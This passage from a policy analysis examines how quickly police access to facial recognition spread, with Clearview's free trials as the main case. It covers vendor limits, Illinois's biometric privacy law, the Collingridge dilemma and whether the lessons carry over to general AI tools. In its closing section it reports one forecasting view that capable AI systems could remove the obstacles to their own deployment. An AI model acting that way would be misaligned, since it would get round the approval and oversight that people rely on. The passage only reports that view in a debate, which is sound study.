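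The regulators in Sweden, Canada and Australia ruled 13 to 22 months after that January. Washington's legislature passed its law 41 months after the Georgetown report, which covered face search in general. At the two faster rates, only an official with existing powers, like New Jersey's attorney general, could have acted in time. A legislature as slow as Washington's would have been late even at the slowest rate.

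The adoption channel largely determines both $k$ and $p_0$.

| Channel | How access spreads | Who has a record first | Time for a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared system | to every eligible agency when the host opens it | the host | before opening, then a few years while use catches up |
| Purchase | one department at a time | budget officers and councils | usually several years |
| Free trial | one officer at a time, by advertisement and invitation | the vendor | months |
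| Feature added to a product already owned | to every customer on release | the vendor or the agency that runs the system | the notice before release, then until people start using it |

When police agencies share one facial recognition system, most of the time available to set rules comes before it opens. Pennsylvania gave all 1,020 of its agencies access in 2012, and about half had run a search by 2016. A legislature that had not acted before the opening therefore had perhaps four years until most agencies were using the system, and it had only one host to regulate.

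Adoption through purchases is slower and leaves records. With the help of federal grants, the share of large agencies with plate readers rose from 19% to 59% in seven years. Those records can still begin late, as Kimery found at the Bureau of Indian Affairs.

Free trials leave the least time to make rules because no one in authority has to approve them and only the company has a full record. Adding a feature to an existing product spreads access even faster, but only to people who already have the product. ICE's app for local police had been out for more than eight months before the press revealed its launch date. A rule made after such a release can affect how people use the tool, but it comes too late to affect who gets access.

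### Rules that can work before use is common

A rule on how officers may use a tool has to reach thousands of departments. Rules on vendors, accounts, databases or purchases can apply at fewer points, and some can exist before the tool does.

**Vendors.** Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, nine years before Clearview's founders registered the company. The law requires private companies to get people's written consent before collecting their faceprints. Civil liberties groups sued Clearview under it in May 2020 and settled two years later. According to the ACLU's *Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*, the company agreed to end free trials for individual officers whose employers had not approved them. CyberScoop reported that this promise also covers federal officers. Clearview also agreed to deny Illinois state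 and local agencies access for five years. The ACLU's *Exhibit 1, Proposed Consent Order* extends that bar to the agencies' individual employees, even on official business, so they cannot get access on their own as officers had through free trials.

The limits required no new law. Litigation took up the two years, so an earlier lawsuit could have brought the limits before most of the spread. By the time of the settlement, the company already claimed 3,100 agencies as users.

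Limits on vendors can leave a large gap if they exempt sales to government. Most recent state privacy laws do not apply to Clearview because it now sells only to law enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *Regulatory dust settles around Clearview, leaving one big facial recognition market*. Voluntary limits bind only the companies that adopt them. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped supplying face recognition to American police in 2020 during the protests against police brutality, as Larsen (2021) recounts in *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change*. Microsoft was to wait for a national law, which Congress still has not passed. Clearview kept selling, so police could still buy the technology.

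In early 2021, Utah's legislature passed a bill that barred state agencies from accepting free trials, BuzzFeed News reported. The bill also required officers to make a written request before a face recognition search, and allowed searches only for a felony or a threat to life. A legislature could have passed the ban on trials in 2015 without foreseeing Clearview, because the ban does not depend on how accurate face recognition is, or even on what the software does. But an officer with a personal phone and e-mail address could easily get around it, and some officers in Alameda ignored a plain vote of their council. It is harder to get around a vendor that refuses unapproved accounts.

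A state can block police from searching its driver's licence photographs before any search takes place, because one state agency holds them. No agency has that control over a gallery scraped from the web. Clearview is still contesting the UK privacy regulator's 2022 order to delete data on British residents. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's arguments that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that the order could end its business. If the company is right about the threat to its business, deletion is the strongest measure anyone has tried against it, but also one of the slowest.

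Somerville later adopted an ordinance that requires police to explain in writing any surveillance technology they want to acquire or use. The council then holds public meetings and votes, Governing reports. Covering use matters because a check on spending alone would miss free trials and borrowed logins. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes something similar for the federal government. The executive branch would need approval from Congress before deploying AI in certain high-risk areas that Congress had named, so Congress would not have to predict every design choice in advance. But officials can only ask permission for deployments they know about, and in 2021 thirteen federal agencies could not say which outside face search systems their staff were using.

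### Early rules and late rules

David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. Once the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

The history of police face search includes examples of both halves. According to Governing, New Orleans considered making police get a judge's approval for each search, but the judges rejected the idea because they did not understand the technology well enough. In Virginia, a strict 2021 law surprised some local police who had grown used to face recognition, and the legislature replaced it the next year. In California, the sponsor of a ban on face recognition with body cameras could get his colleagues to accept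 it for only three years, and an attempt to renew it failed by two votes.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker in these cases than it looks. After New Orleans lifted its ban, police there got approval for only ten requests, and four produced a possible match. The mayor had argued that the city needed the tool to fight a rise in violent crime, so the ban ended for political reasons, before the department had come to rely on the tool. Detroit's police cut their searches from 139 to nine a year even though they still had the software. London, where police scan faces live every day, is a better example of entrenchment.

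Lawyers and policy researchers use the term "pacing problem" for technology developing faster than the laws and institutions around it. Larsen applies it to face recognition in the US and describes a field with conflicting aims and few settled rules. In *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023) list among their concerns that legislation lagged behind use and that courts had paid the subject little attention. They offer lawmakers a way to weigh each kind of use separately, but deliberately avoid specific recommendations because they expect the evidence to keep changing.

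In the thirteen cases, existing law worked quickly where somebody had the power to apply it to one known product. New statutes and internal government policies were slow, so "law lags technology" is too broad a description. The practical remedy is to create general powers early, before anyone knows which product will need them. *Radical Optionality* makes this argument for AI that could transform society, because governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee such systems and can't wait until the systems exist. The Illinois privacy law is a small example, since the only delay it left was the time a lawsuit took.

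### Does the inference hold for other AI?

The best reason to generalise from Clearview is that general AI tools also reach staff without a purchase. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research. Anyone could open a free account, just as any officer could with Clearview, and it would not appear in their employer's contracts. A police force that counts its AI contracts today can therefore miss staff use, just as one that counted its face recognition contracts in 2019 could.

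General AI tools may leave even less time for rules. When a company improves a chatbot, everyone with an account can get the new capability on the same day. Access then has no adoption curve to fit, so forecasters only need to predict how use spreads.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to expect AI use to spread slowly. They argue that inventing a method, building products on it and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. People need time to change their habits, and organisations need longer. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns and regulation to keep adoption slow in tasks with serious consequences, and cite medical devices, which need a regulator's approval.

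Police face search supports half of this argument. Frequent use did lag far behind access, and in 2020 perhaps one American police department in fifty searched often. But access spread quickly even though a false match can put an innocent person in jail. Clearview reached some 1,700 new agencies in under eight months. Adoption is slower in medicine because a body was set up to approve new tools, and no comparable body had to approve a face search tool for police.

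The older history is a stronger argument against alarm about speed. Before Clearview, access to face search took about fifteen years to reach a quarter of American agencies. Legislatures passed nothing in that time, so a longer window would not by itself have produced rules. The first weeks after a newspaper story were more useful to regulators than fifteen years of quiet use. A forecaster should therefore treat the time before public exposure as mostly lost, however long it lasts.

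The sample is also biased. Clearview's logs are public because someone leaked them, and reporters wanted them because oversight had failed. Tools that agencies tried and dropped, or that a regulator handled quietly, leave much less of a record. Suppose that failures of oversight are five times as likely as successes to be well documented, and that 80% of the documented cases are failures. The odds of failure among documented cases are then 4 to 1, so the true odds are 0.8 to 1, and 44% of all cases are failures. The factor of five is invented, but even a modest bias would change the result a good deal. AI report writing, which Utah regulated within thirteen months of its launch, may be as typical a case as Clearview.

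Perhaps the most important objection is that agencies trying a tool do not necessarily depend on it. In February 2022 Clearview's chief executive told Reuters that many of its 3,100 customers were on trials (carried by The Star as *Facial recognition company Clearview AI seeks first big deals, discloses research chief*, 2022). The police in Leawood, Kansas, ran 50 searches and decided against buying. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, searched for two people he knew, got no match and concluded that the tool did not work as advertised. Fort Wayne, Indiana, paid for it but rarely used it. Most of the 1,803 agencies would have lost almost nothing under a rule against Clearview in 2020, so there was still time for rules at 10% adoption and there may still have been at 17%.

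This makes any threshold based on the number of agencies too pessimistic, at least for free trials. A threshold based on intensity of use would be better, such as the month when the typical user runs a search every week, but often only the vendor has that figure, as with Clearview. Clearview's searches kept growing after its agency count stopped growing, so counting agencies can suggest there is still plenty of time for rules when growth in searches shows that time is running out.

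Some researchers doubt that past technologies are a guide to AI. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier tools. The review of forecasting research describes a similar disagreement. One view is that approval procedures, liability and the need to reorganise work will delay adoption however capable the systems become. The other is that sufficiently capable systems could remove the obstacles to their own deployment, which would make past adoption rates uninformative. The history of police face search cannot settle this disagreement, because face search did not help remove the obstacles to its own adoption. People removed them, and one start-up with a mailing list removed most of them in about eight months.

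Narayanan and Kapoor are also cautious about such forecasts. In a later guide on their site AI as Normal Technology, they argue that technical capabilities are easier to predict than their social effects. They also oppose drastic measures. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) quotes their view that getting ordinary policy to work is "hard, but important". The early rules that would have mattered most for Clearview were ordinary policies: a ban on unapproved accounts, a consent requirement for faceprints and a council vote before use.
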